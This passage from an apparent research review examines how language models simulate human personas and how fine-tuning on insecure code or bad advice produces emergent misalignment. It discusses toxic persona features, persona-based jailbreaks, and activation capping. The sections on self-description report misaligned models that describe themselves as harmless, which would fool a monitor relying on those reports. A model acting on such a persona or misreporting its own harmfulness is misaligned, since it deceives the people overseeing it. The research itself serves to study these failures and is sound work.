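All eight models had already been through post-training, so the study can't show whether homogenization begins there. It also includes no large proprietary models, and it compares personas from six countries with an American human reference. Xiao and colleagues expect a worldwide reference to make the models look worse, because it would be harder to cover. But the American reference could also make the models look worse than they are, because an accurate Nigerian persona may answer unlike any of the Americans, and that answer wouldn't count toward coverage.

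A fairer test bases each simulated person on a real one. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, did this with World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. Each persona was a description of about 60 words based on a respondent's age, gender, country, religion and general values. Models predicted the respondents' answers to six questions, and Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions were as spread out as the real answers.

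| Model | Correct predictions | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained only | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| The same model after instruction tuning (Tulu 3) | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 after further training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| That version after training on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.0% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 0.87 |

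Instruction tuning halved the spread and barely changed the accuracy. Training on the survey raised accuracy but narrowed the spread further, more for some countries than others. The most accurate model's spread was 11% of the human spread for Nigeria and 70–87% for the Western, industrialised countries.

Good predictions should vary somewhat less than people's actual answers, because a short description doesn't determine a person's answer. If the description explains a quarter of the variance, the best single guesses for each person will have half the standard deviation of the human answers. Always guessing the most common answer in each country would be right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models, but would show no variation within a country. Ziaei's main results use each model's most probable answer, so they include this effect.

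If a model's probabilities were well calibrated, sampling its answers from them would restore the missing variety. Ziaei tried this with two survey-trained models. For the most accurate one, only 3.7% of the predictions changed and the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51, so that model assigned far too much probability to its top answers. Ziaei did not report the same check for the proprietary models, whose narrow spread may come partly from being asked for a single best guess.

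The pre-trained model's answers, by contrast, vary more than people's. Some of this extra variety is error, since its predictions were on average less accurate than the instruction-tuned version's. Even so, its overall distribution of answers was the closest to the human one. *SimBench* (2025) found a related pattern across many tests, with pre-trained models predicting human answers better than instruction-tuned models where people disagree and worse where they agree.

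Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, compared the internal activity of the two kinds of model. They gave personas progressively more attributes, recorded the activity as the models answered, and measured the average distance between personas. The distances shrank as attributes were added, whereas they should have grown if the extra details made the characters more distinct.

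| Model | Age and gender only | With education, decision style and background | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pre-trained | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B, pre-trained | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, tuned | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, pre-trained | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, tuned | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the collapse, because the tuned models show larger percentage reductions in distance. But the tuned models started with much larger distances and ended with about the same distances as the pre-trained models. For the richest personas, they separated characters as well as the pre-trained models did, or slightly better. The distances may not be comparable between versions, and a difference in internal activity may not appear in the answers.

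Their comparison with human opinions gives somewhat better evidence that tuning does harm. They tested whether pairs of groups that disagree more about politics and moral dilemmas also have personas that disagree more. The pre-trained version had the higher correlation in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. No correlation was above 0.30, so the pre-trained models did poorly too. The researchers had selected pairs of groups that disagree strongly, which leaves less variation and makes a correlation harder to detect.

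Adding much more information about each person also helps less than one might hope. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, then had a model answer as each person, with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt. These "digital twins" were no more accurate than personas based on 14 demographic facts (0.748 against 0.746, where random answers scored 0.629). They were slightly better at ranking people, with an average correlation of 0.20 between their answers and the real ones, compared with 0.15 for the demographic personas. The twins' answers also varied less than people's. A mismatch between the personas and the reference population can't explain the reduced variation, because each twin was matched to the person it simulated.

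### Whether to expect different answers in mathematics

The most extreme uniformity appears on a test with correct answers. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play 15 American school students from poorer and richer families. Each student answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a university admissions test, under three sets of conditions. GPT-5 and Gemini answered every question correctly as every student. Claude answered 95.0% of questions correctly as the poorer students and 91.1% as the richer ones, and a repetition with 45 students and 54 questions confirmed this difference. Among real students, the richer ones score higher. In 2007, students from families earning over $100,000 averaged 556 on the mathematics test, and those from families earning under $30,000 averaged 463.

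A model that gives the right answer as all 15 students may still represent them as different people, though Suresh interprets the results as a collapse of the personas under cognitive load. A student's family income is no reason to get a particular question wrong, and many students from poor families would solve it. The personas' test preparation and school location don't show which mistakes a student would make either. But the model does fail to simulate a class taking a test, because real students from both groups make many mistakes.

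Suresh also compared the written reasoning in correct solutions only and found that family background explained at most 0.43% of the variation. This is weak evidence of collapse, since correct solutions to the same problem tend to look alike whoever writes them. The analysis also pools 28 problems, and the differences between problems probably account for most of the variation. A better comparison would use solutions to one problem at a time, including the wrong ones.

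When the same students answered 16 questions about preferences, such as their attitude to financial risk, their answers varied with background. The average effect sizes were 0.52 to 0.58, but these are inflated because some association appears by chance with only 15 students. For example, with three groups and four answer options, one of the two measures used would average about 0.4 even if background had no influence. Still, several differences were statistically significant in all three models, and more were significant for Claude in the larger repetition. The models could therefore distinguish these students when more than one answer was acceptable.

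Simulated characters can still answer alike when a question has several acceptable answers. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, a 2026 study of non-Western personas, separate characters agreed most when one choice was clearly the sensible one, but 96% also chose the same option in a question about food preference.

A test of mistakes would be fairer if the model were told how its character thinks. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) did this with personas modelled on a group of 473 British and American adults. Each description included a level of *cognitive reflection*, the tendency to question one's first answer. Each test item has a tempting wrong answer. For example, when asked how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long, many people calculate 27 cubic feet, although a hole contains no dirt. A character with low reflection should give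 the tempting answer fairly often.

In four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona got full marks whatever its assigned level. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made the tempting mistakes, but 49–82% of their personas got full marks on a new four-item test, compared with 8% of people. Most of the remaining personas scored 0 or 1. On an older test, Claude Sonnet 5's average was close to the human average, but only 20% of its personas scored 2 or 3 out of 4, compared with 73% of people. All three models had more variance than people on that test because their scores clustered at the two ends. A ratio of standard deviations like Ziaei's would not reveal how few personas had middle scores.

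People's scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.36, while the models' scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.97. The models seem to have treated the assigned level as a general rule for answering well or badly, whereas real people catch some tricks and miss others. Four questions are also a noisy measure of a person's ability, which lowers the human correlation. Turning off step-by-step thinking removed most of the mistakes in Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so these two models appear to need it to play someone who answers without stopping to think.

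On personality questionnaires, the same personas followed their assigned traits closely and produced distributions much nearer to the human ones. Their decisions in everyday situations were less realistic. When writing about how they would respond to conflicting advice about a medicine, they said they would consult regulators and official guidance far more often than people did. Personas assigned a higher level of reflection said they would consult regulators more often, as more reflective people do, so the descriptions had some effect, but the simulated population as a whole was still much too cautious.

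## Fine-tuning experiments on persona collapse

Simulated populations can be too uniform even when nothing has damaged the model, so researchers have to test the same model before and after harmful training to find out whether that training damages its ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5 as released, after fine-tuning on the insecure code of Betley and colleagues, and after fine-tuning on matching code without the security holes.

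The secure-code version is the control. A change that appears in both fine-tuned versions probably comes from training on thousands of coding tasks, so only a difference between them suggests an effect of the harmful content. All the models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in character, with the same 100 personas, ten repetitions and low temperature as the earlier study of susceptibility (S) and robustness (R). The 12 versions gave 360,009 valid ratings and 26 invalid ones, so the fine-tuned models could still fill in a questionnaire.

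### More extreme and less repeatable ratings

Harmful training pushed the characters' answers towards the ends of the scale. Costa and Vicente call this shift polarization. GPT-4o gave extreme ratings 19% of the time as released, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. More than half of the shift also occurred with harmless training.

Across the four models, fine-tuning on insecure code raised S by an average of 70% and lowered R by 75%. Fine-tuning on secure code lowered R by 60%. The table shows the changes for the three models that also appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

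| | S after insecure code | S after secure code | R after insecure code | R after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +112% | −9% | −69% | −43% |
| GPT-4.1 | +37% | −20% | −66% | −54% |
| Qwen3-235B | +61% | +2% | −88% | −77% |

The rise in S is specific to the harmful code, but harmless training also produces most of the fall in R. R is the inverse of the average standard deviation, so the 75% fall after training on harmful code means that the standard deviation became four times as large, and the 60% fall after harmless training means that it became two and a half times as large. Harmless training therefore accounts for four-fifths of the fall in R but only about half of the increase in the standard deviation.

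A low R does not by itself indicate damage either. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o's R fell from 9.8 to about 3.0, close to the 3.3 that Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 scored as released. The fine-tuned model's S of 1.68 is more unusual, since the highest S among the 15 released models was 1.04.

### Why a rise in S can accompany damage

S is supposed to measure how sharply a model distinguishes its characters, but it can rise even when some characters become harder to tell apart. Suppose four characters rate an item 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives a standard deviation of 1.12. If training pushes the first two ratings down to 0 and the last two up to 5, the standard deviation rises to 2.5, the largest possible value. But the ratings no longer distinguish the first character from the second, or the third from the fourth.

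Pushing all four ratings to 5 would also erase differences between the characters, but S would fall to zero. S can therefore rise or fall when a model loses distinctions, so it is hard to interpret without the ratings.

Polarization can also lower R. Suppose a character gives a different answer in one of ten repetitions. The standard deviation is 0.32 if it switches between 3 and 4, and 1.58 if it switches between 0 and 5. The character changes its answer equally often in both cases, but R is five times lower in the second. The rise in S and the fall in R may therefore both result from one change in how the model uses the scale. Counting how often two repetitions disagree, regardless of how far apart the answers are, would help to show whether the characters really change their answers more often.

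Costa and Vicente suggest that during harmful training, the model's representations of "assistant", "helpful" and various kinds of misbehaviour merge, which weakens the distinctions that keep characters apart. The ratings are consistent with this explanation, but also with a model that still represents four different characters and expresses their opinions more crudely.

### Other questionnaires, datasets and tasks

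Costa and Vicente repeated the test with the 44-item Big Five Inventory to check whether the effect was limited to moral questions. They conclude from both questionnaires that characters' ratings are more extreme after harmful training and vary more between repetitions. The moral subject matter is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

The extra extreme ratings could still come from exaggerated traits or from a tendency to agree with everything. Separating the two would require comparing each character's answers to normal and reversed items.

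The researchers also trained Qwen3.5 and the related Qwen3.6 on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, which helps rule out that the effect comes from training on code. But only the medical dataset had a harmless counterpart. The researchers also used larger batches and a learning rate 20 times lower for the advice than for the code, so a difference in the size of the effect between the two could come from the training settings.

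Costa and Vicente used two controls to address a simpler explanation for the fall in R, that fine-tuning makes models erratic at everything. In one, the models repeatedly answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In the other, they had to follow an instruction to look up an answer in a table. The researchers still attribute the changes in the questionnaire results to the personas.

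Tasks like these can miss a general loss of confidence, because they have one right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and damage lowers the right answer's probability to 0.7. At a temperature of 0.1, the model will still choose the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But if the same drop of 0.2 takes the probability of its preferred rating from 0.75 to 0.55, and one other rating has the remaining probability, the model will go from almost never choosing that other rating to choosing it about 12% of the time. A persona's ratings could therefore become less repeatable than answers to knowledge questions even if the damage wasn't specific to personas.

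### The excluded model

The earlier version of the paper included DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Qwen3.5, and Costa and Vicente reported smaller average changes in it, with S rising 55% and R falling 65%. They later excluded DeepSeek because it answered most ordinary questions with code after fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the judge could score only 18 of its 240 replies. DeepSeek's R fell by about 35% in both cases, while its S rose from 0.79 to 0.84 after secure code and to 0.88 after insecure code.

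DeepSeek's S may have stayed low because 75% of its ratings were 5 after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 32% before. Costa and Vicente regard the model as unusually sensitive to any fine-tuning, which is reasonable given the control results. But the evidence of an effect specific to harmful training was also weakest for DeepSeek, and replacing it raised the averages.

Qwen3-235B has a similar problem, because harmless training damaged its ordinary conversation at least as much as harmful training did. GPT-4o scored the coherence of replies to open questions from 0 to 100, and Qwen3's score fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 45.6 after secure code. GPT-4o itself is the clearest case of an effect specific to insecure code. Its coherence stayed above 95 after both kinds of training, while its S more than doubled after insecure code but not after secure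 code.

### A darker character with the repertoire intact

The main rival account is persona reweighting, the change in the Assistant's character that the persona selection model predicts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) provide much of the evidence for it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept.

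The researchers looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice or insecure code. They then steered the model by strengthening or weakening each candidate. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed harmful answers in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

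This suggests that if a model already knows a type of character who gives bad advice, training can quickly fit the examples by strengthening that character, which also strengthens its other habits. Several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm, so the new Assistant may be partly a character who gives terrible advice as a joke. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched a single feature. The model trained on insecure code was the most distinctive.

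The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. One would expect this if the original Assistant were still available and a little training were enough to restore it. However, the test measured only harmful answers, so it can't rule out lasting damage to the model's ability to play characters. Measuring S and R again after the repair would be more informative.

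Newer work supports the idea that harmful training uses characters the model already has. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak personas in four open models, and weakened features for the Assistant's identity. The paper traced the influential features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

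In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) intervened during training. Nadaf first had Qwen2.5-14B read the same response twice, once attributed to a dangerously reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. Because the words were identical, the difference in internal activity had to reflect the supposed speaker. When Nadaf removed the directions that carried this difference, and kept them removed throughout a harmful fine-tune, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

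That is strong evidence that the directions matter, but it comes from one model, and the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task, which left it nothing to generalise from. The method also needs a model that distinguishes reckless speakers from cautious ones before the harmful training starts, and it provides little evidence about how well the model distinguishes a poet from a tour guide afterwards.

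*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is a change of character rather than a collection of errors, because it is coherent, persistent and carries over to new tasks. But coherence can't be assumed if characters answer the same question differently when it is repeated.

### Whether a villain would give these answers

Costa and Vicente tested reweighting by asking the released versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B to play eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a vindictive gossip columnist. If fine-tuning on insecure code simply selected a character like these, the fine-tuned Assistant's profile when answering as itself should resemble those characters' profiles.

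Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a different moral profile from that of the toxic characters. The toxic characters scored low on Harm/Care and Fairness/Reciprocity, and often high on loyalty, authority or purity. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave fairly high ratings on all five foundations, including care and fairness. Qwen3-235B shifted in the same direction, but less, and Qwen3.5 kept a lower score for purity. Costa and Vicente interpret this loss of differences between foundations as a collapse of the Assistant persona itself.

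The comparison rules out a switch to an openly cruel character, but not a switch to some other character. All eight villains boast about their cruelty, whereas a deceitful character would claim to care about suffering and a sarcastic one might claim anything. A tendency to choose high numbers would also produce high scores throughout.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give a different argument against reweighting in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that harmful training generalises much as other training does, most strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts and its average activity on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73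 between distance and harm.

If a system prompt telling a model to be evil makes the whole character evil, it should produce no such pattern. The average correlation was −0.75 in four models trained on insecure code and −0.08 in the same models with an evil prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that the training does not switch a model to a generally evil persona.

The second average, however, combines very different results. The correlations with an evil prompt ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one model, Olmo 3.1, the prompt and the training gave almost the same result. The researchers also averaged the harm scores of up to 20 prompts at a time before correlating them, which reduces noise and makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. Reweighting could also be partial, with a darker character taking over mainly in situations that resemble its training.

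Their account doesn't obviously explain the questionnaire results either. A request to rate a moral statement as a Himalayan tour guide looks nothing like a coding task, so one might expect the questionnaire answers to change little. But the account depends on how far apart the two tasks are inside the model, which nobody can judge from the wording alone.

One of their experiments shows that the dataset matters. They took an Olmo model that had learned bad medical advice and removed a direction associated with insecure-code misalignment. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the direction associated with its own medical-advice misalignment lowered the rate to 1.3%. The training method may also matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that some harmful datasets produced broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B only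 when the method limited how much of the model could change. Costa and Vicente trained their Qwen models with a method of this type, low-rank adaptation.

### Counting the directions that separate personas

Questionnaire ratings can't show whether a model has lost its distinctions between characters or merely stopped expressing them, so Costa and Vicente looked at the internal activity of Qwen3-235B as it processed different persona prompts. They treated each persona as a point in a high-dimensional space and measured how many directions account for the differences between the points.

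Their measure is the *participation ratio*. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along independent directions, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Here are two invented cases with the same total variance:

| Variances along four directions | Calculation | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4² / 4 | 4.0 |
| 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4² / 13.72 | 1.2 |

In the first case, characters differ in four equally important ways. In the second, nearly all the variation lies along one direction, such as from kind to unkind. The ratio stays the same if every persona shifts by the same amount, or if all the distances between them grow by the same factor. A uniform shift towards darker characters therefore can't explain a fall in the ratio.

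After fine-tuning on insecure code, the ratio fell by 10.5% at the model's final layer, which predicts the next piece of text. This was about 7 percentage points more than in the control. Averaged over all 94 layers, the ratio fell only about half a percentage point more than in the control.

The result is consistent with persona-model collapse but is weak evidence for it, because Costa and Vicente trained only one model per condition. Two runs on the same data might differ by as much as the two conditions did. They recalculated the ratio with many random subsets of the personas, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a few characters, but not how much it would vary between training runs. Qwen3-235B is also the model whose ordinary conversation got much worse after harmless training.

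A lower ratio doesn't always mean that distinctions have disappeared, either. If the variances in the first row of the table became 4, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio would fall from 4.0 to 2.6, even though the characters would differ more in one direction and as much as before in the other three. A model that had learned to separate good characters from bad ones more sharply would show this pattern. The observed fall is also concentrated near the output, so it might only reflect a narrower range of answers.

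### The Assistant Axis

A different internal measure tracks which character is active. The direction that *The Assistant Axis* uses to follow a model's drift in conversation comes from a comparison of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, the researchers combined five system prompts with 240 questions, kept the answers in which the model actually played the part, and averaged its internal activity. They did the same for the model's normal answers. The axis is the difference:

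Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity over all the roles.

The researchers tested the direction's effect by steering models along it. When they gave Qwen 3 32B the role of an economist and asked where it came from, its answer named Alibaba as its developer. After they steered it away from the Assistant end, its answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering made some models' responses mystical and theatrical.

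When a model had just played a role far from the Assistant, it was more likely to answer a harmful request in its next reply, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance isn't the same as harmfulness, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant and the demon gives more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant seems to let a model take on a harmful character without forcing it to.

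The researchers used this to keep models in character, with a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's activity at some point and v is the axis, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h·v is the position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the activity sits at 2, the formula moves it up to 5, and if it already sits at 7, nothing changes. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

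The axis and the participation ratio could lead to different conclusions about the same fine-tuned model. Reweighting should move the Assistant's usual position but leave the other characters as spread out as before, while collapse should disturb that spread. Vetter and colleagues found weakened Assistant-identity features, which suggests reweighting but doesn't rule out collapse.

### How misaligned models describe themselves

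If harmful training selects a malicious character, asking the model about itself might reveal the change. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained one copy of each on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on insecure code, then retrained the first copy on correct answers and the second on secure code. This gave 15 versions, including the three originals.

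Each version answered 320 provocative questions ten times, and a judge scored the most harmful of the ten replies to each question. In separate conversations, each version also rated itself as harmful or harmless in four ways: by choosing a word, giving a number, using a rating scale, or answering an unrelated question in one language for "harmful" and another for "harmless". Self-rated and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 15 versions. The table shows averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

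| Version | Measured harm | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.79 is surprising because ordinary models' self-reports predict their behaviour poorly. Much of the difference probably comes from how widely the models' behaviour varies. Suppose a self-rating equals a model's true level of harm plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the true levels have a standard deviation of 0.05, as they might among polite commercial chatbots, the self-ratings will correlate with them at about 0.32. If the true levels have a standard deviation of 0.20, the correlation will be 0.80. The self-ratings are equally accurate in both groups, but the models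 in the second group are easier to tell apart because they differ more.

The questions were also more direct than those of a personality inventory, since they named what the researchers were measuring. The 15 versions came from only three models, so a lasting habit of choosing high or low numbers would affect all five versions of a model alike and hide little of the change between them. The models don't have to examine themselves to give these answers. A model that has taken on a malicious character can describe itself as malicious for the same reason that it gives malicious advice.

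The self-ratings were less accurate after retraining. The insecure-code models and the retrained trivia models caused similar amounts of harm (0.39 and 0.43), but their self-ratings were 0.36 and 0.14. Retraining seems to have improved the Assistant's self-ratings faster than its behaviour, particularly in the two smaller sizes. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have concluded too early that the models were fixed.

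### Harmful models that identify as harmless

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) report a larger exception in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which it resembled. The harm column gives the share of questions to which a version gave at least one clearly harmful reply in ten attempts.

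| Training data | Harm | Identified with the harmful system |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, risky financial or extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first group "coherent" personas and the other three "inverted" ones. The same division appeared, less sharply, in Llama 3.1 70B. Whether a misaligned model describes itself as misaligned therefore seems to depend on its training data. A monitoring system that relied on these self-descriptions would have passed the version with the highest rate of harm.

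The inverted models' self-reports may be less inaccurate than these figures suggest. If the insecure-code model gave a harmful reply 10% of the time, 65% of questions would draw at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. A model that behaves well nine times out of ten could fairly describe itself as resembling the well-behaved system. This explanation is weaker for the security model, which would need a harmful-reply rate of about 30% or more.

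The zeros also exaggerate the contrast. The researchers asked each question ten times and recorded the majority choice, so a model that chose the harmful description four times out of ten would still score 0%. On graded self-ratings like those of Vaugrante and colleagues, the three inverted models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, well above the original model's 0.04. These higher scores may reflect some self-knowledge or only a learned way of answering.

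In a second test, each model was shown one of its own replies beside an invented one, with one reply harmful and the other harmless, and had to pick the one it would be more likely to write. The insecure-code model picked its own reply 97% of the time when it was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial-advice model picked its own reply 99% of the time when it was harmful and at most about half the time when it was harmless. A model that always picked the more harmless text, or always the more harmful one, would produce the same results, so the low scores may not mean that the models fail to recognise their own writing. The test probably measures the same self-image as the first one.

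The division between datasets also helps explain the results of the moral questionnaires. Vaugrante and colleagues gave their models a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Training on wrong trivia reversed the original models' moral leanings on average, as adopting a villain persona would, while training on insecure code strengthened them slightly. Costa and Vicente likewise found that care and fairness scores stayed high after training on insecure code, which may be typical of insecure code rather than of emergent misalignment in general. Their experiments with medical, financial and sports advice are therefore important, because those datasets produced models that openly identified as harmful in Weckauff and colleagues' study.

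*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on a misaligned model's self-descriptions can make another model misaligned. GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and its self-descriptions became generally inconsistent with the original model's. Training a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on these self-descriptions made it misaligned too, mostly in tasks where it acted as an agent. Training on the original model's self-descriptions had no similar effect.

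Training may improve models' reports about themselves. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models and measured how their safety had changed. They then trained a small add-on that makes a model describe such changes in itself. It worked to some extent even on models and types of harm not included in its training. Because the add-on reads the effects of fine-tuning from the model's internal activity, its reports may depend less on the character the model is playing.

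Without such help, we can't tell from an inconsistent self-report whether the persona model has collapsed. An insecure-code model that behaves badly but describes itself as good could have an incoherent persona, or it could be consistently playing a character who lies.

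## Combining instruments to tell persona collapse from other causes

When a model's behaviour and self-description disagree, the harmful training may have damaged its persona, or the two instruments may never have agreed. To find out, researchers need to know how closely the instruments agreed before the training, and whether they agreed because they measure the same trait or because they share a format. Psychologists have used the multitrait-multimethod matrix to separate these two sources of agreement since 1959.

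### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. They argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method.

Suppose a model plays 100 characters. Each one fills in a questionnaire and chooses actions in vignettes, and both instruments give scores for respect for authority and concern about harm. These are invented correlations across the characters:

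| | Authority, questionnaire | Harm, questionnaire | Authority, vignettes | Harm, vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Harm, questionnaire | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Authority, vignettes | 0.60 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Harm, vignettes | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.82) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The correlations between the same trait on different instruments, 0.60 and 0.55, measure convergent validity. Different traits on different instruments correlate at only 0.10 and 0.12, which suggests that the two traits are nearly unrelated. But they correlate at 0.45 within the questionnaire and 0.30 within the vignettes. The extra correlation comes from the shared method. For instance, characters who favour high numbers score high on both traits in the questionnaire.

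Campbell and Fiske required same-trait correlations to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits, whether those traits were measured by different methods or the same one. The invented table meets these requirements. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to be related to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, which takes at least three traits to check properly.

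Tests on people often fail to isolate the trait they are meant to measure. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of the same trait. A researcher who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

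### A test on simulated users

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to simulated users, characters that stand in for people when developers test a chatbot. Four models played 75 well-known fictional characters and public figures. Each character rated itself on 18 items, chose actions in 30 everyday situations and answered 18 open questions, and a judge model scored the answers to the open questions. All three instruments measured the same six narrow traits, such as respectfulness and productiveness.

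The mean correlation between scores for the same trait on different instruments was 0.73. The researchers described the characters in five ways, which gave 20 combinations of model and description and 360 tests in all. The same-trait correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests, higher than the correlations between different traits on different instruments in 79%, and higher than those between different traits on the same instrument in 71%. It met all three criteria in 68% of the tests. For personas built from single conversations in two collections of real chats, it met all three in 75% of the tests for one collection and 63% for the other.

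Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while the other four traits passed only about half of theirs. Creative imagination did worst, but some of its failures may accurately reflect the character, since creative imagination and intellectual curiosity both belong to Openness and a curious character may well be imaginative too.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the scores could identify a character. They compared each character's choices in the everyday situations with all 75 self-descriptions, and the closest match was the character's own 15% of the time, against 1.3% by chance. That rate is modest, but each comparison used only six scores.

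The matrix can expose a bias that affects one method, but not a bias that affects all of them. If a model stereotypes soldiers as respectful, its soldiers will be respectful in ratings, choices and essays alike. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and one of their results suggests that the problem matters. When the model had to infer a character's traits from quotations, it played a fairly consistent character, but often not the one that fans recognised. Its self-ratings correlated with its choices at 0.68 to 0.81, but with the ratings of fans on a website at only about 0.30. When the prompt stated the traits, the correlation with the fans' ratings was 0.95.

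### Why this does not validate tests of the Assistant

The 75 characters differ a great deal, so even rough instruments can rank them similarly. The Assistant is a single character, so to get variation researchers have to compare the Assistants of different models, which differ much less, or the same Assistant before and after training. An assigned character also has a description in the prompt, which the model can use for every instrument. The Assistant usually has no such description, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model's stated intentions mostly stopped predicting its behaviour once they were no longer in its context.

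Contreras built a matrix for 25 models answering as themselves, using the new questionnaire and the Big Five Inventory as the two methods. Both are self-ratings, so a habit of agreeing could raise the correlations between them. The comparison with people's ratings of behaviour is more informative, and the average correlation there was close to zero.

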